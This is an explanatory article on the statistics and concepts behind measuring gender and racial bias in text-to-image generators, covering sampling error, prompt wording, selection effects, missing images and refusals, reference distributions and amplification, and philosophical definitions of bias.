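To work out the average gap for a balanced generator, imagine adding the images one at a time and tracking the difference between the number of men and the number of women. When the counts are level, the next image always makes the difference 1. When they aren't, the next image is equally likely to widen or narrow the difference by 1, so on average it changes nothing. The expected difference after n images is therefore the expected number of times the counts were level just before a new image, including the start. Adding up those probabilities and dividing by n gives, for an even number of images,

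expected absolute gap = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2 / (πn)),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the images. The first row of the table gives the result for a balanced generator. The other rows show the same calculation for generators that favour men.

| True share of men | True gap | Expected gap, 10 images | Expected gap, 20 images | Expected gap, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
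| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove this inflation. With 100 prompts and 20 images each, a perfectly balanced generator would nearly always get a mean absolute gap between 0.15 and 0.20. A generator could therefore still score 0.18 after a method had removed all of its bias.

Scores are also hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of images per prompt. A balanced generator tested with 10 images per prompt scores 0.25, so it looks worse than a generator that draws 60% men and scores 0.20 when tested with 100 images per prompt.

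Squaring the gap makes the inflation easy to remove. The quantity

(n × gap² − 1) / (n − 1)

equals the square of the true gap on average, whatever the number of images. For the lawyers it is (20 × 0.16 − 1) / 19, or about 0.12, compared with an uncorrected square of 0.16. It is negative for prompts whose counts are nearly level, and those negative values have to stay in the average for the correction to work.

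### More prompts or more images per prompt

Generating more images of lawyers gives a better estimate for lawyers, but it says nothing about the professions that the researchers left off their list. If m prompts are a random sample of some larger set and each produces n images, the variance of the average share of men is

σ²/m + w/(mn),

where σ² is the variance of the true shares between prompts and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance within a prompt. Increasing n shrinks only the second term.

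Suppose the average share of men is 60% and the standard deviation between prompts is 30 percentage points. The table shows three ways to allocate 2,000 images.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | 95% margin for the average share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | ±18.7 points |
| 100 | 20 | ±6.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | ±2.1 points |

The usual formula for a proportion assumes that all 2,000 images are independent and gives a margin of ±2.1 points in every case. For the study with 10 prompts, that margin is nine times too small. Even unlimited images from those 10 prompts would leave a margin of ±18.6 points.

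Real generators do vary this much between prompts. If every GPT-4o prompt had produced men at the overall rate of 79%, all 20 images would have shown the same gender for about 1% of prompts, but OpenAI reported 54%.

Using fewer images per prompt can therefore save money. Under the same assumptions, a margin of ±5 points takes about 150 prompts with 20 images each (3,000 images) or about 185 prompts with five images each (925 images). One image per prompt is the most efficient way to estimate the overall share, but a researcher needs several per prompt to tell whether individual prompts are skewed.

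### Small changes in wording

These margins assume that the prompts are a random sample, but researchers usually write them, and choices that seem trivial can change the result. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023), four prompts for an early version of Stable Diffusion began with "A photo with the face of" and differed only in the ending. The shares for each prompt come from human labels, so an automated judge can't have caused the differences between them.

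| Ending of the prompt | Share of women | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 0.63 |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 0.55 |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 0.48 |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 0.10 |

With about 500 images per prompt, chance could shift the results by only a few percentage points either way. A study that used "a person" would have found nearly equal numbers of men and women, while one that used "one person" would have found more than three men for every woman. When the researchers ran two of the prompts from the same random starting points, some of the people changed gender but kept the same pose.

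Newer generators can be just as unstable, at least when the language changes. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested eight generators released between 2023 and 2025 with the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing." They made 1,000 images with each generator and used FairFace to label gender. Kolors, a Chinese model, produced 46.2% women with the English prompt and 0.3% with a direct Chinese translation, which didn't specify gender either. The English figure is precise to within about three points for that prompt, but it is no guide to what Kolors produces in Chinese. The other three Chinese generators showed no comparable drop.

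Translating a prompt changes it more than replacing "one" with "a", so this doesn't mean that newer generators are as sensitive to small edits as the old Stable Diffusion was. Wei and colleagues also compared "sad" with "unhappy" and found that both words produced almost the same mix of genders and races in all eight generators. Age was less stable, particularly for FLUX, and "unhappy" tended to produce more middle-aged and older men. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on this choice of word, which is fair for gender and race but rests on one pair of synonyms.

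Prompt words that don't mention gender can still change the share of men in the images. Adding "angry" to the prompt raised it from 57.6% to 95.4% across the eight generators, while adding "happy" hardly changed it. A benchmark's overall gender balance could therefore depend on how many of its prompts describe angry people.

The scene described in the prompt also affects the result. Using 300 candidate cases for IMPLICIT-Bench, Dai and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 3 three versions of each neutral prompt: the original scene, a different scene with the same subject, and the plain template "a photo of" followed by the subject. For the 246 subjects that can be drawn alone, the judge recognised one of the two attributes in 33.3% of images from the original scenes, 19.6% from the different scenes and 24.5% from the templates.

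The versions also gave different results for individual subjects. A subject's lean towards the stereotype had a mean squared difference of 0.198 between the original scene and the template, about twice the 0.095 that random relabelling of the images would produce. A result for "a photo of a nurse" is therefore a poor guide to how the generator draws a nurse in a particular situation.

Many of the "neutral" scenes hinted at one attribute, which partly explains the difference from the template. A language model that read only the prompts found such a hint in 63% of the original scenes, compared with 2% of the templates. But for the 86 subjects whose scene contained no hint, the difference was still well above chance (0.167 against 0.097).

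### Selecting cases by their result

A benchmark's prompts can also be unrepresentative because its developers chose them for the images they produced. Dai and colleagues started from 4,705 candidate cases based on stereotypes in two existing text datasets. Qwen-Image drew three images for each prompt, and the researchers used the 0–5 ratings from Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 to calculate

lean = |neutral − anti-stereotype| − |neutral − stereotype|,

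where each word stands for the rating of that prompt's image. If the neutral image gets 4, the stereotype image 5 and the anti-stereotype image 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2, so the neutral image is closer to the stereotype. They kept a case if its average lean over the three sets of images was positive under at least one judge. That left 1,831 cases, or 39%.

The aim was to focus on scenes where the generator has a stereotyped default, to test whether explicit requests can overcome it. The design is sensible for that purpose, but it can also select prompts whose images were skewed by chance. For example, if a generator with no gender preference makes three images for each of many prompts, and a researcher keeps only the prompts that gave more men than women, an average of 75% of the people in the kept images will be men. New images from the same prompts will average 50% men.

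Dai and colleagues measured how much of the lean was due to chance. They drew 300 kept and 300 rejected cases at random and used Qwen-Image to generate new images for them. The table gives the results under Qwen3-VL for the 598 cases with complete images.

| | Images used for selection | Fresh images |
|---|---|---|
| Kept cases that lean towards the stereotype | 86.6% | 61.2% |
| Rejected cases that lean towards the stereotype | 0% | 8.7% |
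| Average lean of kept cases | +1.73 | +1.20 |
| Average lean of rejected cases | −2.54 | −1.61 |

The first figure is below 100% because some cases qualified only under the other judge, Gemma-4. Of the kept cases that had leaned towards the stereotype under Qwen3-VL, 66% did so again.

On fresh images, the kept cases were seven times as likely as the rejected ones to lean towards the stereotype (61.2% against 8.7%), so the selection clearly found a real difference. But the kept cases' average lean fell by almost a third. Applying the two rates to all 1,831 kept and 2,874 rejected cases gives an estimate of about 1,370 cases, or roughly 29% of the 4,705 candidates, that would lean towards the stereotype on fresh images.

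The benchmark's main result, that 52% of Qwen-Image's neutral images show the stereotype, covers only the 39% of candidate cases that the researchers kept, and it comes from the same images they used to choose those cases. It doesn't estimate how often Qwen-Image draws stereotypes in ordinary use or across the full list of candidates, and Dai and colleagues warn that the selected cases are not a random sample of prompts. New images of the same cases would probably give a figure below 52%.

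The average also combines very different cases. According to Qwen3-VL, all three neutral images showed the stereotype in 42% of the kept cases, and none did in 36%.

Reusing the selection images is especially problematic when comparing generators. In the same 1,831 cases, 45.3% of Stable Diffusion 3's neutral images showed the stereotype. Some of its apparent advantage over Qwen-Image could arise because the researchers used Qwen-Image's pictures to select the cases.

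The benchmark's finding about explicit requests is better supported, because Dai and colleagues repeated that test with new images. They grouped the 300 kept cases by their original neutral images, then measured how well Qwen-Image followed requests in the new ones. Where all three original images had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97.6% of requests for the stereotype and 51.9% of requests for the opposite. Luck in the original images can't explain this difference, because it was measured in new ones.

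### Images that never reach the judge

Some images are excluded before scoring. CLIP-Prob's filter is an extreme example, since it discarded most of the usable images. A face detector can also exclude usable images, though this is harder to notice.

Wei and colleagues discarded every image in which their detector found no face and generated replacements until each set contained 1,000 faces. With a neutral prompt, they rejected at most 1.8% of any generator's images. With a "fearful" prompt, they rejected 29.1% for Wan2.1 and 20.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, because some generators often drew frightened people covering their faces with their hands. "Fearful" had the highest average rejection rate, although "angry" had a higher rate for three of the eight generators.

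The replacements restore the sample size, but the sample still lacks pictures with covered faces. If women cover their faces more often than men in these images, the remaining faces will include too many men.

It is possible to calculate how far missing images could move a share without knowing anything about them. If a fraction r is missing and the measured share of men among the rest is m, the share in the full set lies between

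(1 − r) × m and (1 − r) × m + r.

If 29.1% of the images are missing and 70% of the people in the remaining images are men, the share of men in the full set could be anywhere from 50% to 79%. The lower figure assumes that every missing image shows a woman, and the upper one that every missing image shows a man.

This range is often too wide to be useful, but it can be narrow enough to support a result. Across the eight generators, adding "fearful" raised the share of men from 57.6% to 73.3%. The average rejection rate was 7.5% with that word and 0.4% without it. Shifting each share by its full rejection rate in the direction that shrinks the increase still leaves about 8 points, so missing faces can't account for the whole effect.

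Refusals can cause a larger loss of images. Google's Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) returned no picture for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' neutral requests. It refused 44.0% of the prompts about race, 29.9% about religion and 19.0% about professions. GPT Image 2 returned nothing for only 0.3%. Some of the refused prompts, such as "Brahmin people in a general social perception", would be odd requests for any illustrator, but because of the refusals, the researchers scored the two generators on different sets of prompts.

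Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average stereotype rating of the four generators tested, at 3.16 out of 5, followed by Stable Diffusion 3 (3.22), Qwen-Image (3.39) and GPT Image 2 (3.49). However, some of Nano Banana 2's pictures were missing. Its average would have been 2.49 if they had all been rated 0 and 3.55 if they had all been rated 5, so it could belong anywhere in the ranking.

Dai and colleagues also reported a more informative comparison on shared prompts, using 297 cases in which all four generators had returned at least one picture. Qwen3-VL gave Nano Banana 2 the lowest average rating, 2.87, followed by Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.11. Only 45 of Nano Banana 2's 891 pictures were missing. Even if Qwen3-VL had rated all of them 5, the average would have risen only to 2.97, so the refusals can't change its rank on these prompts. The rank does depend on the judge, because InternVL3 gave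 Stable Diffusion 3 the lowest rating. The comparison also leaves out the 245 prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused every time.

Researchers measuring bias in the pictures that reach users can leave refused requests out of the average, since a refusal produces no picture. But if they want to know what the generator would draw without its safeguards, they have to treat refusals as missing data.

A very large sample does not prevent this problem. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) studied photographs in LAION-5B, a collection used to train image generators. The collection stores links rather than pictures, and they could retrieve images from 464,161 (46%) of the 1,004,277 links they sampled. They found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse and labelled them with FairFace and DeepFace.

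Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of ±0.51 points, correctly calculated from the 37,331 faces in the English part of the collection, the smaller of its two parts. But the margin covers only random sampling error among the faces they could retrieve. Pictures that disappear from the web may well differ from those that stay, for example if online shops delete their photographs sooner than museums do.

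In the English part, 54.6% of the links failed. The bias from missing images is

fraction missing × (share among the retrieved − share among the missing).

If the share of men were 10 points lower among the missing faces than among the retrieved ones, the reported share would be about 5.5 points too high, more than ten times the stated margin. Even a one-point difference would produce an error larger than the margin. This assumes that missing and retrieved images contain faces equally often. With a measured share of 57% men, roughly FairFace's figure for the English part, the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 80%.

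Those extremes shouldn't be treated as likely, but a margin of ±0.51 points is far too narrow. The study's own classifiers differed by much more than that, with FairFace labelling 57% to 61% of the faces as men and DeepFace more than 70%. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues discuss classifier error among their limitations, but not the failed links. Their sample is better evidence about the pictures a developer could download today than about the full collection available when earlier generators were trained.

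### Designing a better sample

A benchmark's average depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Suppose a generator draws 90% men for "a lawyer" and 10% men for "a nurse". In a benchmark with one prompt for each, the average is 50% men. If users ask for lawyers four times as often as nurses, 74% of the people in the images they receive are men. Researchers who want to describe what users receive should sample prompts from real requests, or at least weight their prompts by how often people ask for each subject.

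Users' real prompts include settings, moods and languages that prompt templates leave out. These prompts are hard to obtain because the companies that run image generators hold the best records and have good reasons to keep them private. Public collections of prompts are an alternative, but the people who share their prompts may not be typical users. Templates are still useful for comparing two versions of a generator because they keep the wording fixed. Testing several paraphrases of each template would show whether the comparison depends on one phrase.

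The interval should reflect how the images were grouped. A simple method is to draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the images for each one, recalculate the score, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Dai and colleagues do this for their main results, treating each case as a unit. Paraphrases of the same request should stay together too, because they don't provide independent evidence about different subjects. When two generators are given the same prompts, the researcher should apply the procedure to the difference between their scores, which cancels much of the variation between prompts.

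A researcher who picks prompts because of their results should generate new images before reporting a rate. Three images per prompt are a reasonable minimum for picking the prompts. In IMPLICIT-Bench, the leans from two sets of images correlated at 0.62, so an average of three sets has an estimated reliability of 3 × 0.62 / (1 + 2 × 0.62) = 0.83, where 1 would mean that chance played no part. The new images can then be limited to the selected prompts and a sample of the rejected ones, which shows what the selection missed.

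Finally, a study should report how many images it requested, how many the generator returned, and how many the researchers or their software discarded, separately for each type of prompt. Dai and colleagues recommend publishing refusal rates next to the bias scores and advise against guessing the missing results. The bounds for missing images can go in the same table, since they can be calculated from just the measured share and the number missing.

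## What the generated images are compared with

Even if a perfect judge found, from a million images, that a generator draws women in 30% of its pictures of some occupation, that figure alone would not show whether the generator is biased. It has to be compared with a reference distribution, and the choice of reference can change the result from too few women to too many.

### One generator, four verdicts

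Suppose women make up 34% of workers in the occupation and 25% of the people in the generator's training images of it. The table compares the generator's 30% with the four kinds of reference in use.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Verdict on 30% women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too few |
| Workforce | 34% | 4 points too few |
| Training images | 25% | 5 points more than the generator learned from |
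| Plausible readings of the prompt | some women and some men | both appear, so neither is missing |

Some of these verdicts require many more images than others. The 95% margin of error around 30% falls below 20 points with about 20 images, below 5 points with about 320, and below 4 points with about 500.

Judge error also matters more when the reference figure is close to the figure for the generated images. A judge with a hit rate of 90% for both genders would measure the 30% in the generated images as 34%, which would appear to match the workforce exactly. The same judge would measure the 25% in the training images as 30%, so the comparison with the training data would still correctly show a higher share in the generated images. Much of the error cancels in that comparison, as it does between two generators, because the judge measures both sets of images. Employment figures come from surveys,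 so the error doesn't cancel in the comparison with the workforce.

### Equal shares

Comparing generated images with equal shares for each group requires no demographic statistics and doesn't make today's inequalities the target. It also makes studies easier to compare. *EmergencyBias* (2026) used this comparison to test seven generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on pictures of emergencies, and none produced equal shares.

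An equal-share target depends on how researchers group people. It is 14% for each of FairFace's seven racial groups but 25% for each group if there are four. Equal shares also make little sense for some prompts, such as "a medieval knight". *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) uses them as a "simple fairness reference" and leaves open which distribution would be fair in a given context.

Researchers also have to decide how far from an equal split counts as bias. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50 images per profession and treated a statistically significant departure from a 1:1 ratio as a sign of bias. A generator that draws 40% women would pass such a test about three times in four with 50 images, but would almost always fail with 500.

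### The real population

The best argument for comparing the images with the actual workforce is that pictures can mislead people about the world. If a generator draws 34% women for an occupation that is 34% female, viewers get an accurate impression of who does the job. But to make this comparison, researchers have to choose a country, a year and an official occupational category.

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial generators with 75 prompts and one image per prompt. For stereotypically male professions, the images showed 11.94 points more men than the US workforce and 8.48 points more than the global workforce. For stereotypically female professions, they showed 5.61 points fewer men than the US workforce and 2.90 points fewer than the global workforce, but neither difference was statistically significant. Contreras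 had four language models look up the workforce figures and used the median, so these figures are rough.

Contreras measures amplification as

(distance of the images from 50% / distance of the workforce from 50% − 1) × 100.

By this measure, Runway's Gen-4 exaggerated the US imbalance by 43.81%, the most of any generator, although 46.7% of the people in its images were men. Amazon's Nova Canvas had the best result, reducing the imbalance by 58.51%. The next table adds the simple difference between the images and the workforce, calculated from the average shares for each type of profession.

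| | Men in male professions | Men in female professions | Average distance from 50% | Average distance from US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1% | 17.0% | 32.0 points | 0 |
| Gen-4 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 46.0 | 14.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 88.0% | 24.0% | 32.0 | 7.0 |
| Nova Canvas | 64.0% | 37.5% | 13.3 | 18.8 |

Nova Canvas is much closer than Gen-4 to an even split, but Gen-4 did slightly better if the aim is an accurate picture of who does these jobs in the US. Each share is based on about 25 images, so the table illustrates how the choice of reference affects the comparison but doesn't reliably rank the models.

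Imagen 4 Fast scored +0.60% against the US workforce and −2.00% against the global one. A score that close to zero does not mean the images match the workforce, because the generator drew about 7 points too many men in both mostly male and mostly female professions. The excess counts as amplification in the male professions and as reduction in the female ones, so the two nearly cancel. The change of sign between the two comparisons means little, because a single image would move the score by about 6 points.

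An occupation's name may fit several official categories. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. Women made up 8% to 20% of the people these versions drew for "cleaner". Gupta and Brown cite US figures in which women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, and they use a weighted average of 46%. They argue that the generators draw too few women whichever category is used. But the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists US figures in which 17% of cleaners are women, and by that figure the same images would be roughly accurate.

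The figures also vary by country and year. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by Finnish statistics and notes that some would belong in a different group elsewhere. Its groups are broad enough that 64.8% women in Ideogram's images counted as a match for occupations that are 60% to 90% female. Gupta and Brown used 2023 figures in which florists are 65% female, while *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found no published share for florists in the 2025 figures.

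Some studies check only whether the majority gender's share rises or falls, which can hide a reversal. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that generators show a higher share of men on average than the US workforce. It labels an occupation "amplified" if the workforce's majority gender has a larger share in the images and "reduced" if it has a smaller one. An occupation that is 60% female in reality and 20% female in the images would count as "reduced", even though the images are mostly male and more lopsided than the workforce.

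A change in the formula can also look like an effect of the reference. Gupta and Brown found that the average distance from an even split was 28.9 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 29.1 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Compared with the workforce, the average shortfall of women fell from 27.1 to 20.4 points. The results differ mainly because the first measure averages absolute distances, while the second lets surpluses and shortfalls cancel. Women make up almost exactly 50% of the workforce on average over the 20 occupations, so the second measure gives nearly the same result against an even split, with the shortfall falling from 27.0 to 20.1 points. The newer generator produced more images of women overall, but its individual occupations were about as far from an even split as before.

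### The training data and the amplification paradox

Comparing generated images with the generator's training data helps developers find the source of an imbalance. If the generator only reproduces an imbalance in the data, they can look for the cause there. If it exaggerates the imbalance, something in the generator's training or use is adding to it. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) warns that many claims of "bias amplification" compare images with real-world statistics, which can't distinguish these cases. However, a generator can match its training data and still produce badly skewed images if the data is badly skewed. Outsiders can make the comparison only if the developer discloses the training data.

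In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with images from the models' training data. They could do this because both models were trained on captioned images in LAION-5B, which is public. They chose 62 occupations, wrote four prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt with each model. For comparison, they randomly selected 500 training images per occupation from those whose captions mentioned it.

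A face detector and CLIP assigned genders to both sets. The researchers kept only images with a single face for which CLIP was at least 90% sure, the same rule that made CLIP-Prob discard most usable images. They then calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. If 25% of the training engineers and 10% of the generated ones are women, the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

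On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 points. But unlike the test prompts, the captions in the training data often state the person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

In the sample, 17.6% of the mechanics were women. Removing the captions that state a gender leaves 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so the share of women falls to about 9%. Of the mechanics generated with the first prompt, 1.6% were women, so the apparent amplification drops from 16 points to about 7, even though the generated images are the same.

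Captions also describe clothes, activities and places, and they use some words differently. A "president" in a caption may run a company or a basketball team, while the generator mostly drew heads of state. To allow for this, Seshadri and colleagues selected the 500 captions per occupation that were most similar to each prompt, as measured by a language model.

| Training images used as the reference | Average amplification |
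|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions that resemble the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

A last experiment used the original training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This is partly because a caption that specifies a gender, such as "female mechanic", nearly always produces an image of that gender. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is better evidence that the generator mostly reproduced the gender balance of its training data.

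Mismatched text therefore explains much of the original 12.57 points, but someone who types "a photo of an engineer" still sees a smaller share of women than the training images of engineers contain. The 4.35 points are the better estimate of what the generator adds when prompts and captions are similar, while the 12.57 points better describe the difference between the training images and what a short prompt returns. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which would address the mismatch.

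Their averages also leave out every occupation in which the majority gender changed. Women were 65.2% of supervisors in the training images but 18.3% in the pictures from the first prompt, and the average excludes this 47-point fall. In five occupations, the majority gender changed for all four prompts in both versions of the generator. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. Women were 30.2% of surgeons in the training images, 82.5% in the pictures from "A photo of the face of a surgeon" and 15.6% in those from "A portrait photo of a surgeon".

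### Generators without prompts

Generators that take no text avoid mismatched captions. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained such generators on celebrity portraits and fashion photographs. Most were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. A classifier labelled 10,000 generated images and a set of real photographs held back from training.

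Zhang and colleagues define bias as the difference between an attribute's share and its share in an ideal reference. The change in bias from data to generator is then

|(P_generated − P_ideal) − (P_data − P_ideal)| = |P_generated − P_data|.

The ideal share cancels, so researchers can measure the change without agreeing on what would be fair.

Clear-cut attributes, such as being male, shifted by an average of 0.71 percentage points on the portraits and 0.98 on the fashion photographs. Attributes on a spectrum, such as smiling or looking young, shifted by an average of 3.25 and 4.73 points. Zhang and colleagues trace this difference to the classifier's cut-off. Few faces are close to the classifier's line between male and female, but many are close to its line between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in expression moves a lot of them across it. Part of a measured shift in smiling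 or youth may therefore come from the choice of cut-off.

The small shift for clear-cut attributes fits the explanation by Seshadri and colleagues, since amplification nearly disappears when there is no text. This evidence is limited, however, because large text-to-image generators differ in other ways. They normally use guidance, a setting that makes the picture follow the prompt more closely and reduces variety. Roos and colleagues found that such settings can increase or decrease amplification without retraining.

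*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi and Hassan, 2025) found that generators with more layers drew the majority groups in their training data more often. Given the same random noise, a shallow generator sometimes drew a blond man where a deeper one drew a blond woman or a man with darker hair. Zhang and colleagues found smaller shifts in their larger generator, but they had made it wider, not deeper, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

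### Plausible readings of the prompt

There are no statistics to compare the images with for most details of a picture, such as the setting or the style. MINETHEGAP (Cohen and colleagues, December 2025) instead compares 15 generated images with 15 interpretations of the prompt written by a language model. For "A photo of a doctor", the interpretations include a male doctor, a female doctor, a doctor in an emergency room and a doctor holding a stethoscope.

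CLIP measures the similarity of every reading to every image. For each reading, the method finds the image that fits it best. If the best fit is still poor, the images miss that reading. The method sorts the 15 best fits and takes the fourth lowest, which allows for a few odd readings. It then does the same in the other direction, finding the best reading for each image, and calculates

score = ½ × (fourth-lowest fit for readings + fourth-lowest fit for images) / average similarity.

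A lower score means more bias. MINETHEGAP uses the score to search for biased prompts. In each round it keeps the five lowest-scoring prompts out of 15, has the language model write two variations of each, and adds five new prompts.

The method works for any prompt and can show what is missing, but it measures whether each reading appears, not how often. One convincing image of a female doctor is enough to match the reading "a female doctor". The generator that draws 30% women would include at least one woman in 99.5% of sets of 15 images, and one that draws 10% women would do so in about 80%.

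The score can also change little when a gender is missing from the images. Only one of the 15 readings for "A photo of a doctor" specifies a woman. If a generator stops drawing women and nothing else changes, that reading drops to the bottom of the sorted list, and the fourth-lowest fit becomes the one that used to be third lowest. Cohen and colleagues can avoid this by instructing the language model to vary only gender, race and age, but then the method again needs a list of attributes.

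The researchers acknowledge that the language model may itself be biased and that CLIP can detect only the features it is sensitive to. The language model's readings of a prompt can also be wrong. For "A landmark in daylight", it proposed "A futuristic cityscape in artificial light", so a generator could lose points for following the prompt.

To check the score against people's judgements, Cohen and colleagues showed participants pairs of prompts, one from the search and one random, each with its 15 images. Thirty people answered each of the 40 questions, choosing the set that looked less biased in details the prompt left open. The difference in score correlated at 0.71 with the share of people choosing each set. This is encouraging, but the figure is probably a little high, because the fourth-lowest cut-off also gave the highest correlation in this study.

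By this score, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the least biased of four generators, followed by versions 2.1 and 3, and FLUX.1 Schnell was the most biased. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports instead that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are less biased. Its score rewards an even spread of extra objects but penalises anything the prompt didn't request, such as a tree behind an apple. A varied setting can therefore improve the first score and worsen part of the second. The two studies also used different prompts and judges, so the choice of reference may not fully explain the disagreement.

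### Validating a score against the workforce

Cohen and colleagues also ranked 40 occupations by the bias score of their Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and compared this with a ranking by the size of each occupation's gender majority in US statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Replacing CLIP with each of two similar models lowered it to 0.63 and 0.62. This test used fixed combinations of gender and race instead of the language model's readings, so the result doesn't validate those readings.

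Correlation with the workforce is also indirect evidence about the score. A high correlation requires the images to follow the workforce and the score to follow the images. If a future generator drew men and women equally often in all 40 occupations, an accurate gender score would be about the same for each occupation. It would then hardly correlate with the workforce and would do badly on this test.

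The test can also miss errors, because it ranks occupations by the size of their gender majority, regardless of which gender that is. For example, hairdressers are 92% female in the statistics. If a generator drew 92% of hairdressers as men, the majority would be the same size, and the occupation could keep its place in the ranking.

The correlation also doesn't mean that images matching the workforce are unbiased. A generator that copied the workforce exactly would draw almost only male plumbers, and an evaluator that did well on this test would rate those images as highly biased. The test uses workforce statistics as a proxy for how lopsided the images are, which human labels for the same images would measure directly.

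Deliberately changing the images gives clearer evidence. Raising the guidance setting is known to make images less varied. When Cohen and colleagues raised it in three versions of Stable Diffusion, the scores moved towards more bias, as expected. This supports the score as a measure of variety, whether in the people shown or in background details such as the grass behind a dog.

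## Deciding whether a visual difference is a harmful bias

To decide which visual differences are harmful biases, researchers need a norm that the images violate and some account of who is harmed. Correct labels, a large sample and a stated reference distribution only let them establish that a difference exists. For example, they might find that a generator shows women in 3% of its pictures of judges, or that it puts every dog on grass. Both results are far from an even mix, but few people would consider the second a social problem.

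### Three meanings of "bias"

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. In the US figures the paper cites, women are 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions are statistically biased compared with the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on how the imbalance arose and on what a just distribution of jobs would look like.

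Meeting a moral standard can require a statistical bias. Danks and London imagine developers training a healthcare allocation algorithm on altered data so that it doesn't preserve an unjust status quo. Adjusting an image generator to draw as many female as male engineers is similar, since the change deliberately departs from the gender ratio in the workforce.

They also describe interpretation bias, a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. A developer introduces this bias by treating the distance from an even split as a measure of harm, even if the score is accurate.

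In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias more narrowly, as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A coin that lands heads too often is biased because it departs from the standard of a fair coin, but saying so doesn't criticise the coin. Calling a referee biased is a criticism, because a referee who favours one team breaks a norm of impartiality.

The review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that many systematic mistakes aren't biases. Its example is a referee who misapplies the same rule against both teams equally often. A generator that drew six fingers on everybody would likewise seem incompetent, not biased. If it drew six fingers only on Black people, it would be biased, because it would treat similar cases differently for no relevant reason.

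Equal treatment doesn't make the pictures acceptable. For example, a generator that sexualised men and women equally would show no difference between them, but its pictures could still demean both.

*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) takes another approach, treating a bias as whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. For example, people see a shaded circle as bulging outwards or inwards based on an assumption that light comes from above. This assumption is usually helpful because sunlight does come from above. A neutral prompt leaves many details open, so every generator needs biases in this sense, and removing all of them is impossible.

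Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical biases don't involve an open question. In image generation, the prompt "a photo of a nurse" leaves the nurse's gender open, but "a male nurse" doesn't, so a generator that draws a woman for the second prompt has failed to follow an instruction.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the word "bias" has a neutral sense. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) doubts that it does. Readers who share this doubt will take "bias score" as an accusation, even if the researchers mean only how far the images are from an even split.

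Other researchers use "bias" to mean a cause of harm. In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues criticised how loosely their field defined bias in language technology. Wan and colleagues cite them when asking that definitions of bias in image generation start from social harms. The meanings are connected because, as Stinson (2022) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, a merely statistical bias can have moral consequences. For instance, a generator that slightly favours the most common kind of picture in its training data may almost stop depicting a minority.

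### Kinds of harm

Biased images can contribute to allocational harm, in which people lose something such as a job or their freedom. Wan and colleagues give the example of police using a generator to sketch suspects. They cite a finding that Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to more than 80% of the "inmates" it generated, although people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison is between skin tone and race, which Wan and colleagues warn against confusing. The risk also depends on whether someone uses the generator to sketch suspects.

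Representational harm, by contrast, is in the depiction itself. It takes several forms, and a judge would have to measure something different for each.

| Harm | Example in generated images | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | Hardly any female judges | The group's share for neutral prompts |
| Stereotyping | Pink cars for women, black cars for men | How often a feature appears with one group and not another |
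| Erasure | A group never appears, even on request | Refusals and failures for prompts that name the group |
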